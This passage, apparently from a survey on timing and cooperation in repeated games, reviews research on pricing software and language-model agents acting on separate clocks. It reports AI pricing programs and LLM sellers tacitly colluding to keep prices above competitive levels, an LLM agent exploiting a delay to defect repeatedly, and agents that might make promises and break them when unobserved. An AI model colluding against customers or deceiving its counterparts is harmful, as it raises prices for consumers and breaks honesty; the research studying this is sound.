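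Different checking times do more harm when the record is a continuously fluctuating score than when it is a series of events such as product failures. Everyone soon learns of a failure, but a score that one side saw may never appear to the other. Suppose both sides have agreed to stop cooperating if the score falls within a certain range. When a customer sees a score right at the edge of this range, there is about a 50 percent chance that the firm saw one on the other side of the edge, even if it checked only a moment earlier or later. Fudenberg and Olszewski find that the loss compared with full cooperation is then at least twice as large as when both see the same score, provided the firm gains from low quality even when nobody buys. They prove this only for strategies that use such cutoffs.

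Signals can also arrive after an unpredictable delay. Suppose the server keeps an accurate log of both agents' actions, but each entry can take up to 20 seconds to reach either agent. A may learn that B defected before B knows that A has seen it. If A retaliates immediately, the agents can't easily agree on who is punishing whom.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) solves the problem of late signals by having agents wait. If every signal arrives within K rounds, the agents divide the game into K + 1 separate threads and respond only to what happened earlier in the same thread. With one-second rounds and K = 20, the first thread consists of seconds 0, 21, 42 and so on, and the second starts at seconds 1, 22 and 43. By the time the agents act in a thread, both have received every signal from its earlier rounds. Each signal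 must carry a timestamp so that they know which thread it belongs to.

Each thread is a repeated game without delays, but its rounds are K+1 seconds apart. If the discount factor is δ per second, it is δ^(K+1) per round of a thread. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma needs a discount factor of at least ½ per round, so the database agents need δ²¹ ≥ ½, or δ ≥ 0.968. The relationship must then last about 31 seconds on average, instead of two. A fixed reaction lag of 21 seconds under perfect observation requires the same δ, so threads do not offset the delay itself, but they keep uncertainty about who has seen what from raising the requirement further.

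The method also works if there is no limit on the delay, or if a few signals never arrive. The players choose enough threads to make a late signal unlikely, although more threads require more patience. With two players and almost perfect signals, Fudenberg and colleagues prove a folk theorem without communication. If the signals are noisy, the players also send each other messages about what they have seen, and may return to mutual defection if their reports conflict. This works only if a player who has missed a signal thinks someone else probably received it. Otherwise, the player could invent a report with little risk of being contradicted.

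### An experiment with noise and delay

In theory, people who see noisy signals should cooperate more if the signals arrive in batches. Evdokimov and Rahman tested this with 248 students at the University of Minnesota. In each 0.15-second period, paired players earned 15 points each if both cooperated and 2 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 20 and the other player got nothing. They couldn't see each other's choices or their own earnings until the session ended. Instead, they saw a line that rose with probability ¾ in each period if both cooperated and ½ otherwise. Each game lasted 700 periods on average, or 105 seconds.

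A downward step is twice as likely after a defection, so the formula for bad events gives a best payoff of 15 − 5/(2 − 1) = 10 points per period. Evdokimov and Rahman prove that if the signals arrive in real time, the two players' average payoff can't exceed 10 points in any equilibrium based on public information. If the signals arrive every 15 seconds, each player could earn more than 14.5 points.

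Contrary to this prediction, players cooperated less when signals arrived in batches. With real-time signals, they cooperated 56 percent of the time and earned 9.9 points per period. Delivering signals in batches reduced cooperation by 10 percentage points and earnings by 1.25 points. Delay had also reduced earnings in an earlier pilot with 66 people. Delay seems to have had most of its effect at the start, because the effect is no longer significant after accounting for each pair's opening choices. Evdokimov and Rahman suggest that delay makes it harder to learn what kind of opponent one has. The theory leaves out this problem because players in equilibrium already know each other's strategies.

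In other sessions, players could make non-binding announcements about how often they planned to cooperate and how they would respond to the signals. This raised cooperation by 11 percentage points and earnings by 1.4 points. With announcements and real-time signals, players earned significantly more than the theoretical maximum of 10. The announcements were informative. On average, players said they would cooperate 63 percent of the time and did so 69 percent of the time.

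Evdokimov and Rahman also slowed the game to one period per second. Nobody can react within 0.15 seconds, so players in the fast game saw several signals before each decision, which should in theory have helped them. If a reaction took two periods, for example, the best payoff would rise from 10 to 13.3 points. The slower clock removed this advantage, but cooperation did not change significantly. Only 42 people played the slow version, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

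Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had people choose output in a market with noisy prices and varied how long they had to wait before changing it. Reacting quickly did not help them collude. Both experiments suggest that noise removes the large benefit of speed seen in Friedman and Oprea's games with perfect observation. The evidence that batches help is much weaker, at least for people who have just met and must work out a strategy for themselves. Programs would not face the same difficulty if their developers had already chosen a good rule for reading the batches.

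### What AI agents can observe about each other

If the database server publishes each agent's query rate, the agents observe each other accurately but with a delay, as in the earlier case of Nishimoto and colleagues' language-model agents. Publishing the rates in batches would then only lengthen each agent's reaction lag, so the operator should publish each entry as soon as possible, with a timestamp and the name of the agent responsible.

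Many agents see only outcomes, not what other agents do. If the server reports time-outs to everyone, fast agents can sustain some cooperation, provided that flooding makes time-outs much more frequent. Cooperation is harder if they see only an average response time that drifts up and down with the total load. With only two agents, each knows its own query rate and may be able to infer the other's, but noise makes the inference unreliable over short periods. This is close to the situation in which Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that collusion fails, and making the agents faster could make the problem worse.

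The operator could then publish a total for each agent at regular intervals, as the lysine producers' trade association did. Asking the agents to check the response time less often would not be enough, because each would gain by checking it secretly. An operator who wanted to prevent collusion, for example between sellers on an online marketplace, could instead reveal only combined figures, updated as they change. Whether pricing programs collude in practice also depends on other factors, including how they learn.

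Agents can also tell each other what they are doing, but the messages may be false. A can flood the server while claiming to keep to the moderate rate, and B cannot check. A report of a time-out is different if both agents normally receive the same alert, because B can compare A's report with the alert it received. Fudenberg and colleagues' equilibria use messages of this kind. Evdokimov and Rahman's players benefited even from promises that nobody could verify, perhaps because most players intended to keep them. An agent trained only to maximise its own score might make the same promise and break it whenever the signals were too noisy to reveal that it had.

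## Pricing software as a field case

Sellers' pricing programs are the best-documented case of software agents that act at different times and watch one another. Cooperation here means keeping prices high at customers' expense. Two sellers of similar products earn more if both keep their prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other, much as each database agent gains by flooding the server. Because prices are posted, sellers can see who undercut whom, which the firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's noisy market could not.

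Pricing programs have been common for years. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that more than a third of the sellers of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices by 2015. Some programs follow a fixed rule, while others learn by trial and error. Both kinds can raise prices, but for different reasons.

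### When one seller can change its price more often

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows that prices can rise simply because one seller updates more often than the other. Neither seller has to punish the other or remember past prices.

In the example, two sellers offer similar products that cost nothing to supply. A seller that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells 1 − p + p′ units, so its most profitable price is (1 + p′)/2. If both set their prices at the same moment, each charges 1 and earns 1.

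Now suppose A sets its price once a week, while B can change its price at any time. Whatever price p A chooses, B will respond almost at once with (1 + p)/2. A therefore expects to sell 1 − p + (1 + p)/2 units, and its profit is highest when it charges 1.50. B then charges 1.25. The middle row of the table shows what happens if B can change its price only once during the week, halfway through:

| B can change its price | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
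|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when A does | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice a week | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| At any time | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

A has less reason to cut its price because B would respond by cutting its own price by half as much, so A's cut would win fewer customers. If B's price were fixed at 1.25 for the week, A would earn more by charging about 1.13. B would then want to charge less too, and so on until both were back at 1.

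Unequal speed harmed both database agents in the earlier example, but here it helps both sellers because B's best reply to a high price is a fairly high price. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to cooperation is defection. B earns slightly more than the 1.50 it would get if both sellers colluded perfectly.

The sellers also have a reason to keep their speeds different. If both update twice a week at the same times, the price falls back to 1. Either seller would then give up as much as 8 percent of its profit to become the slower one. If both update once a week, either would pay up to 21 percent of its profit to become the faster one.

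### Prices at five online retailers

Brown and MacKay recorded the hourly prices of seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. The retailers updated at very different intervals, and the slower ones charged more for identical products:

| Retailer's price updates | Average price compared with the fastest retailer |
|---|---|
| Within the hour (fastest) | – |
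| Within the hour | 7% higher |
| Daily, early in the morning | 10% higher |
| Weekly, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| Weekly, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The two fastest retailers also responded to the slower ones. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the fastest changed its own price for that product 13 percent more often than usual, and the second fastest did so 34 percent more often. The response took two or three days to show up, even though these retailers could change a price within the hour.

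To estimate how much the differences in speed matter, Brown and MacKay fitted a demand model to the data and simulated a market in which all five retailers set their prices simultaneously. Actual prices were 5.2 percent higher on average than in the simulation. The retailers' profits were 9.6 percent higher, and the benefit to consumers was 4.1 percent lower. This estimate assumes that the theory is right about how the retailers compete, so it can't be a test of the theory.

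In the simulation, the weekly retailers would charge 32 and 36 percent more than the fastest one even if all the retailers set prices simultaneously. Differences in speed raise prices across the market, but they don't explain the largest gaps between retailers in the table. In the model, those gaps come from differences in demand, for example because the weekly retailers' customers are less likely to shop elsewhere.

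### Speed combined with a fixed rule

Firms usually rewrite a pricing program much less often than the program changes prices, so the program commits them to a rule for a while. Suppose both sellers in the first example react instantly, and each has committed to charging 1 plus a third of the other's price. Both then charge 1.50, the price that maximises their joint profit. If A replaces its rule with a fixed price of 1.20, B's rule lowers B's price to 1.40, and A earns 1.44 instead of 1.50. No fixed price would earn A more than 1.50.

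B's rule is not a harsh punishment. Commitment matters because B could earn more by abandoning its rule and charging 1.25 while A charges 1.50. Other rules of this simple form can support almost any pair of prices, but Brown and MacKay give reasons to expect high ones. In their simulations, sellers that experimented with such rules mostly ended up charging more than the competitive price.

Pricing rules can also interact in ways that neither seller intended. In 2011, one bookseller on Amazon set its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, until one reached nearly $24 million.

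Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, separate the effects of speed and commitment. One seller uses pricing software, and its rival cares only about current profit. They use a different demand formula, in which the competitive price is again 1 but perfect collusion would raise it to 2. The table gives the software user's price first:

| | No commitment | Full commitment |
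|---|---|---|
| **No speed advantage** | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.14, 1.05 |
| **Instant reaction** | 1.05, 1.14 | 1.93, 2.15 |

Speed or commitment alone raises neither price by more than 14 percent, but together they roughly double both. The software charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise switches at once to the most profitable price against the rival's. The rival earns about 0.76 whether or not it charges 2.15, so it has no reason to refuse. The software user earns 1.21, compared with 0.75 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It could earn 1.43 for a while by undercutting the rival's price of 2.15, and only its commitment prevents this.

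This is a form of punishment, but only one seller designs it. The rival doesn't need to care about the future, though it does need to know the rule or discover it. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, a rival that sets prices with a learning rule quickly reaches much the same outcome.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could discover collusive strategies without being told to look for them. In their main experiment, two sellers set prices simultaneously in each period. Each used a simple method called Q-learning, keeping a table that estimated the long-run profit from each possible price, given what both sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, each table held 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates.

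After each period, the program moves the estimate for the price it has just charged part of the way towards

profit this period + δ × (highest estimate in the new situation),

where δ is the discount factor. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens. These experiments become rarer over time.

The programs could not communicate, but their prices settled well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to their old prices. Calvano and colleagues consider this punishment essential because economists count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments gives sellers a reason to maintain them.

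Researchers usually measure the result by how far profits have moved from competition towards monopoly:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The measure is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), the competitive price in Calvano's market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Each seller earns 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The paper's neural-network programs charged 1.65 on average. A moderate price rise can look large on this measure. Two sellers that both charged 1.65 would each earn 0.288, which gives a score of 0.57, although the price is only 38 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

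In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had the programs take turns because competing sellers are unlikely to update at the same time. As in the alternating-move games discussed earlier, each price stands while the other seller responds. Each program only needs to consider its rival's current price, so it has far fewer estimates to learn.

When Klein's programs had few prices to choose from, they often reached collusive equilibria sustained through punishment. With more prices available, they increasingly fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one raised its price sharply and the process began again. The average price stayed above the competitive level, but the cycles were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one program could have done better. Calvano and colleagues object to this setup, in which sellers must hold each price for two periods, because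 real software can change prices quickly and the holding period may itself help sellers coordinate.

### Sellers on separate clocks

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) studies two pricing programs that update at random moments. Whenever one updates, the other also updates with probability q, so they always update together if q is 1 and independently if q is 0. The effect of timing depended on what the programs could see.

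Some of the pricing programs had data only on their own profit, so they could not punish a rival, but they still kept prices high when they updated their estimates at the same time. In a simple case, each program can charge either a high or a low price. While both charge the low price, each lowers its estimate of what that price earns and leaves its estimate for the high price unchanged. In both programs, the low-price estimate falls below the high-price estimate at about the same time, so both switch to the high price and earn more. If they update at different times, one switches while the other's price is still low, earns little and switches back, so high prices largely disappear.

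In a second version, each program could see its rival's average price since its own last update, and the programs colluded only when q was high. In a third version, each program could see its rival's current price, and the programs still colluded when q was 0, with clear signs of punishment. Moving at different times therefore does little to prevent collusion if each program can see its rival's current price.

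Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms could give pricing programs averages over time instead of rivals' current prices. But customers still need the current prices, and a program can collect them from the same web pages, so the rule would also have to restrict automated collection. Their experiments include only two identical sellers that update equally often on average, so they don't cover the differences in speed that Brown and MacKay study.

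### Doubts about learned collusion

Calvano's programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to converge. At one update an hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years, and at one a minute, almost a year, during which demand might change. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. Calvano and colleagues reply that their programs began to raise prices much earlier, and that they chose a slow method to show that such collusion was possible at all. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and others in which Q-learning programs stopped colluding outside the environment they were trained in.

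Conjeaud and colleagues also cite critics who attribute the high prices to poor exploration. Abada and Lambin argue that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting is profitable. Epivent and Lambin found that programs retaliated against price rises as well as price cuts, which is hard to explain if retaliation is meant to keep prices high.

Calvano and colleagues' main defence is that their programs' strategies were best replies to each other, or nearly so. If that is true, the programs were not missing a profitable price cut. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, distinguishes programs that explore at random from those that explore mechanically, and maintains that random exploration leads to genuine collusion. This answers the objection for their own experiments, but high prices in other simulations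 may still be a mistake.

One such mistake, easy to make in practice, is to estimate demand from a seller's own prices and ignore its rivals'. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that do this. If two sellers' prices happen to rise together, each loses fewer customers than it would have lost by raising its price alone. Each seller's program then underestimates how much customers care about price and charges too much, without either seller punishing or even watching the other.

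### Evidence from petrol stations

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if more than one of these measures jumped at about the same time. Stations may adopt software because they already expect higher margins, so the researchers based their estimates on adoption decisions across a whole brand.

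According to a 2020 working paper, adopting pricing software raised gas stations' margins by about 9 percent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

Brown and MacKay's model of unequal speeds predicts that prices will rise when only one seller adopts faster software, but this did not happen in Germany. Brown and MacKay suggest that the German result may instead reflect collusion or commitment by both sellers. The year-long delay is some evidence of learning, though it may have been the station owners who learned, by adjusting their software's settings.

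Evidence from another petrol market gives more support to the speed explanation. Brown and MacKay cite a study by Byrne and others in which a legal settlement stopped a retailer from quickly observing and responding to rivals' prices. The study found that differences in pricing frequency raised prices.

Western Australia has gone furthest in making sellers change prices simultaneously. Since 2001, its FuelWatch scheme has required all petrol stations to do so once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic research links the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion. They also report that competition increased in Germany, which publishes current prices but doesn't require simultaneous changes. The two markets differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about timing alone. But a one-day delay is unlikely to prevent collusion between stations that expect to compete for years,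 because cooperation can survive longer delays when the relationship is longer.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices in a new market without long training in it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two of them in Calvano's market. They told each model to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion, describe the demand function or reveal that the rival was a computer. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. In a 2026 version of the paper, the result also held for the more recent GPT-5.2 and for sellers that used different pricing agents.

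Small changes in the prompt affected profits. When the prompt repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, profits came close to the monopoly level. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, profits were lower but still above the competitive level. The first prompt also led the models to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then charged substantially more. The models also responded to a rival's low price by lowering their own prices for several periods, though the response weakened over time.

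These models moved simultaneously, once per period, and the market was paused while they reasoned. Other recent experiments also proceed in periods. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a study in which language-model firms chose quantities of several products and divided the markets between them without communicating. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that real sellers update at varying frequencies, but its sellers also act period by period. None of this work shows what happens when one language model can respond several times before another moves. For a shop that changes its prices once a day, a few minutes of reasoning would hardly matter compared with how often the owner runs the agent.

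### Telling speed, commitment and punishment apart

A seller's response to a price cut is a poor guide to why prices are high. In the first example, suppose A lowers its price from 1.50 to 1.20. A fast rival that only maximises its current profit would lower its own price by 0.15, while one following the rule that sustains full collusion would lower it by only 0.10. Brown and MacKay point out that such a rule looks like ordinary competition to anyone without detailed knowledge of demand. Calvano and colleagues can recognise punishment because they know the demand in their market and can test how each program would respond to any price cut, whereas a competition authority usually sees only the prices.

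A new technology often changes several things at once. The airline fare system that Friedman and Oprea describe combined fast fare changes with a view of rivals' fares, so the higher fares under it don't show which of the two mattered. Pricing software also adds commitment to a rule. The most useful field evidence comes from cases where only one seller's technology changed, as with the petrol retailer in the legal settlement, or where researchers can compare markets with one adopter and two. Even then, researchers can't tell from the German results whether two programs learned to punish or their owners committed them to suitable rules.

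In Fish and colleagues' experiment, prices stayed high even though neither seller could respond to the other before the next period, so fast reaction is not necessary for high prices. Replacing the models' reasoning produced results that suggest they kept prices high partly because they expected retaliation.

A regulator that misjudges the cause of high prices could raise them further. Requiring all sellers to update at the same moments would remove the faster seller's advantage in Brown and MacKay's model and bring prices down, but it would make collusion easier for Conjeaud and colleagues' learning programs.

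## Language-model agents in games with a running clock

In the pricing experiments with language models, the market paused while each model reasoned, which a real database server would not do. Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 do include timing, either by simulating a delay between agents or by keeping the game running while the models compute. Nishimoto and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with simulated delays is the closest to the theory.

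### Two agents and a slow server

The two agents ran on GPT-5-mini in some trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in others. Each trial lasted 60 simulated seconds. Once a second, each agent received both players' current actions and scores and a list of action changes from the last 15 seconds. The agent then described the other player's personality, predicted what would follow from cooperating and from defecting, and chose an action. The prompt told the agent to maximise its own reward and mentioned the delay, but did not suggest exploiting it.

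In each trial, both agents had the same delay of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds. The reaction lag was roughly the delay plus up to a second until the other agent next chose. Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten trials for each delay and counted the outcomes in the last 20 seconds. With both models, mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Exploitation, where one agent defects while the other cooperates, followed the opposite pattern. Mutual defection hardly changed.

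In one trial with a five-second delay, an agent defected, saw no response and wrote: "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience". It then defected again. The prompt had mentioned the delay, so the agent could have worked out that a response might still be coming. An agent can evidently exploit a delay without calculating how much it stands to gain, by mistaking the lack of an immediate response for a decision not to retaliate.

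### A recovery that theory does not predict

Friedman and Oprea's formula for games with a known end predicts that cooperation falls steadily as the delay grows. Nishimoto and colleagues set the payoffs T, R and P at 5, 3 and 1. If S has its usual value of 0, the median pair should cooperate for 71 percent of the minute with a five-second delay, 41 percent with ten seconds, 12 percent with fifteen and not at all with twenty.

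The formula predicts even less cooperation in the last 20 seconds, the period in which Nishimoto and colleagues measured it. With a five-second delay, it predicts that the median pair will stop cooperating at about second 42, and so cooperate for only 12 percent of that period. With longer delays, it predicts that cooperation will end before the period begins. Yet the agents cooperated more with delays of 15 and 20 seconds than with moderate delays.

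The formula also fails to predict what replaced cooperation. In the theory, exploitation lasts for one lag, and then both players defect until the end. In the experiment, longer delays changed how often one agent exploited the other but had little effect on mutual defection.

One possible reason is that the agents did not plan for the end. Nishimoto and colleagues don't mention the length of the trial in their description of the prompt. If the agents didn't know when the game would stop but expected it to last another minute on average, the earlier threshold of 42 seconds would apply, and cooperation could be an equilibrium at all five delays. That could explain why some cooperation survived a 20-second delay, but not why there was less of it at five or ten seconds.

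### Chains of retaliation

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the U shape to two effects. A longer delay gives each agent more reason to defect. The agents also played something close to tit for tat, so one defection could set off a chain in which they took turns exploiting each other. But such chains form less often when the delay is long, because each reply takes longer to arrive.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes a parallel case in a game played in rounds. Two agents played 30 rounds without exchanging messages. One defected in round 6 to test the other. They then retaliated out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other punished it. By round 20 each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In another game, two agents that could talk recovered after two rounds of mutual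 defection. These are single games chosen as illustrations, but they show that language models can fall into such chains of retaliation. The silent agents also reached a worse outcome than Nishimoto and colleagues observed, since they got stuck in mutual defection.

Nishimoto and colleagues checked their explanation with a simple model that contains no language models. A player copies the other player's last visible action with probability p, set at 0.8 or 0.9. Otherwise, it defects with probability αD, where D is the delay in seconds and α is 0.1 or 0.2. With 500 trials per point, the model largely reproduced the U shape.

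However, the U shape in this model depends on the trial being short. Copying passes defections back and forth without adding or removing any. In a long trial, each player's chance of defecting therefore settles at αD, whatever p is. With α at 0.1, that is 50 percent for a five-second delay and 100 percent for ten seconds or more. A longer delay only makes the players take longer to get there. If they start by cooperating and p is 0.9, the model gives roughly these rates of mutual cooperation:

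| Delay | Last 20 seconds of a one-minute trial | Very long trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 47% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 39% | 0% |
| 15 seconds | 56% | 0% |
| 20 seconds | 66% | 0% |

Cooperation recovers at 15 and 20 seconds only because the minute runs out before defection has spread.

The same may be true of the language models. With a 20-second delay, an agent's first choice takes effect at second 20, and the other agent's first reply takes effect at second 40, just as the counting starts. With a five-second delay, there is time for about six rounds of replies before second 40. A ten-minute trial would show whether long delays make chains of retaliation rarer or just slower. Cooperation might not collapse in such a trial, because the agents often returned to cooperation after a single defection, and the simple model doesn't include such returns.

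The 15-second history is another possible cause. With a 20-second delay, an agent's defection has dropped out of the history before the other agent's reply takes effect. The agent never sees the two together, so it may not recognise the reply as retaliation. The recovery begins at a delay of 15 seconds, the length of the history.

### Limits of the experiment

Ten trials per delay are enough to reveal a large effect but not to measure it precisely. Every agent had the same assigned personality, with the highest possible scores for agreeableness and neuroticism and the lowest for conscientiousness. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the agents' quick return to cooperation to their agreeableness. Less agreeable agents might have settled into mutual defection, in which case cooperation would not have recovered at long delays. Both models are well behind those that researchers tested later in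 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

Nishimoto and colleagues are concerned about unequal delays, but the experiment did not include them. They propose that operators monitor delays and even them out, for example by moving the server that connects the agents to a place where they all have the same latency. In the theory, cooperation between otherwise identical agents depends on the slower one's lag, so evening out the delays would help only if it made the slower agent faster.

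The largest gap between this experiment and real deployment is that the simulated clock stops while the models compute. An agent could reason for a minute about a single choice while only one second passed in the game. The experiment therefore tests how models respond to network delay but leaves out their thinking time, which is often longer.

### Games that do not wait for the model

No published experiment appears to have measured cooperation in a repeated dilemma where the models' real computing time counts. The closest experiments use a one-shot game, a negotiation, or a team with a shared goal.

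The one-off game comes from *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026). Four agents, each running on a different model, have about a minute to talk and choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food. An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing one get 1 point each, and a larger group gets nothing. An agent that chooses the fourth room, called the death room, loses 1 point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and it can warn the others or keep quiet. Choices are final, and everyone sees them at once.

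The game continued while the models computed, so faster models could act more often. GPT-5.6 Terra took a median of 2.4 seconds per turn and had 13 turns in a game, while Grok 4.6 took 8.7 seconds and had 4. Speed made little difference to the results. Among agents that didn't know which room to avoid, the fastest model entered the death room in 33 percent of games and the slowest in 39 percent, but the second fastest did so in 25 percent. For the agent that did know, Casey and colleagues found no relationship between speed and its chance of getting a food room to itself. These results are weak evidence about reaction lags in a repeated game, because no agent in *Four Bridges* can retaliate.

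Slowness may have mattered more when the informed agent was honest. In a separate set of games, the informed agent ran on a slower model than the others and got a room to itself in 80 percent of games. This fell to 27 percent after Casey and colleagues adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. One reason they give is that the faster agents could act on the informed agent's warning before it had claimed a room.

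*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents had four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract. Each message used up extra time, as if someone had spoken it aloud. GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when they were told the time limit only once, at the start, and in 32 percent when every message included a countdown. When the limit was set in turns (five to nine) rather than minutes, they almost always agreed.

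The agents could negotiate, but they did not adapt to passing time. A repeated instruction to act with urgency worked better than the countdown, so the problem was not only knowing the exact time. A language model with a clock may therefore still fail to plan backwards from the end, as the theory assumes agents do. Such an agent could keep cooperating past the point where defecting would benefit it, but in these negotiations, both sides usually lost the deal when agents failed to respond to the deadline.

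### Teams under time pressure

Agents that share a goal have no reason to defect, so experiments with teams test only whether they can coordinate in time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, had four agents collect coins in a shooting game while automatic guns fired at them. In one version the game waited for the models, and in another it moved on every 40 milliseconds. The agents could not send messages. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns show how a single agent did on a similar task:

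| Player | Typical response time | Team, game waits | Team, game runs | Alone, game waits | Alone, game runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 seconds | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 seconds | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 seconds | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Rule-based program | Almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that cooperative tasks are especially sensitive to delay. The table supports this only for the slower models. Gemini kept 5 percent of its score in a team and 17 percent alone, but Qwen kept a larger share in a team than alone. Much of the loss comes from acting too late in a fast game, with or without teammates. The simple program lost none of its score and beat every language model in the team game with a running clock.

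Agents can still fail at teamwork when the game is paused. In the game used in *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), one agent can see a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it, so they have to talk. With the clock running, none of the five models tested defused any of ten bombs with several puzzles each, while ten pairs of people defused 2.8 of the ten on average. On bombs with a single puzzle, the models succeeded 9.5 percent of the time with the clock running and 24.4 percent with it paused. They hallucinated details, lost track of the puzzle and rarely recovered from mistakes.

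*Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026) also reports that teams generally succeeded less often when the game world kept running. Each model call typically took about 20 seconds, and agents that negotiated a plan among themselves spent more of their time planning. In the repeated dilemma, messages can repair cooperation after a mistake, but a message that takes 20 seconds to compose would add to the time lost.

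### Trading thought for speed

When an agent responds more slowly, its rival has longer to profit from a defection, so the experiments on time pressure are relevant to cooperation even when they involve only one agent. They measure how much a model loses by answering quickly and how much it loses by thinking for longer.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) varied the speed of the world while keeping the model the same. With very high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra passed 9 percent of the hardest real-time tasks at normal speed, 17 percent when the world ran four times slower, 48 percent at sixteen times slower and 75 percent when the world waited for the model. With low effort, it passed 8 percent at normal speed. The extra reasoning helped little at normal speed because it used up time in which the model could have acted.

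Other models show the same conflict. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closed. When the environment waited, more reasoning helped all six models compared. When it kept running, the effect was mixed. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 percent of tasks with the clock paused and 14 percent with it running. The paper also used a clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens the model wrote, to remove the effect of hardware speed. Claude then completed 30 percent, so faster hardware alone would not remove the problem.

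For this reason, a model that does better when games pause for its responses can do worse when they keep running. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which only chooses among listed actions and took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused. When they kept running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

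More coordination, like more reasoning, can slow agents' responses. Wang and colleagues had one Gemini model control all four players in the coin game. This improved the team's score when the game waited for the model to respond, but it raised the response time from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds and gave little or no benefit at the fastest game speed.

In some markets, other agents reward speed directly. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents shopping for customers strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. This turns the sale into a race to move first, even though the customer loses nothing by waiting. A shopping agent could end the race by comparing offers in batches.

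Several researchers have tried to combine careful thought with quick action. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran quick and slow reasoning together and found that the combination consistently did better than either alone under time pressure. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) proposes training models with the clock running and showing them new observations as they arrive instead of only after each action. In the dilemma, this could help an agent notice a defection sooner.

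Pan and colleagues used the slower model, GPT-6.1-sol, only between games. It studied Jev's failures, tested corrections with the clock paused and wrote instructions for Jev. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average score from 13.5 to 24.2. A database agent could prepare its response to flooding in the same way, but Pan and colleagues tested the method only in single-player games, where no opponent adapts.

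## What round-based tests of AI cooperation measure

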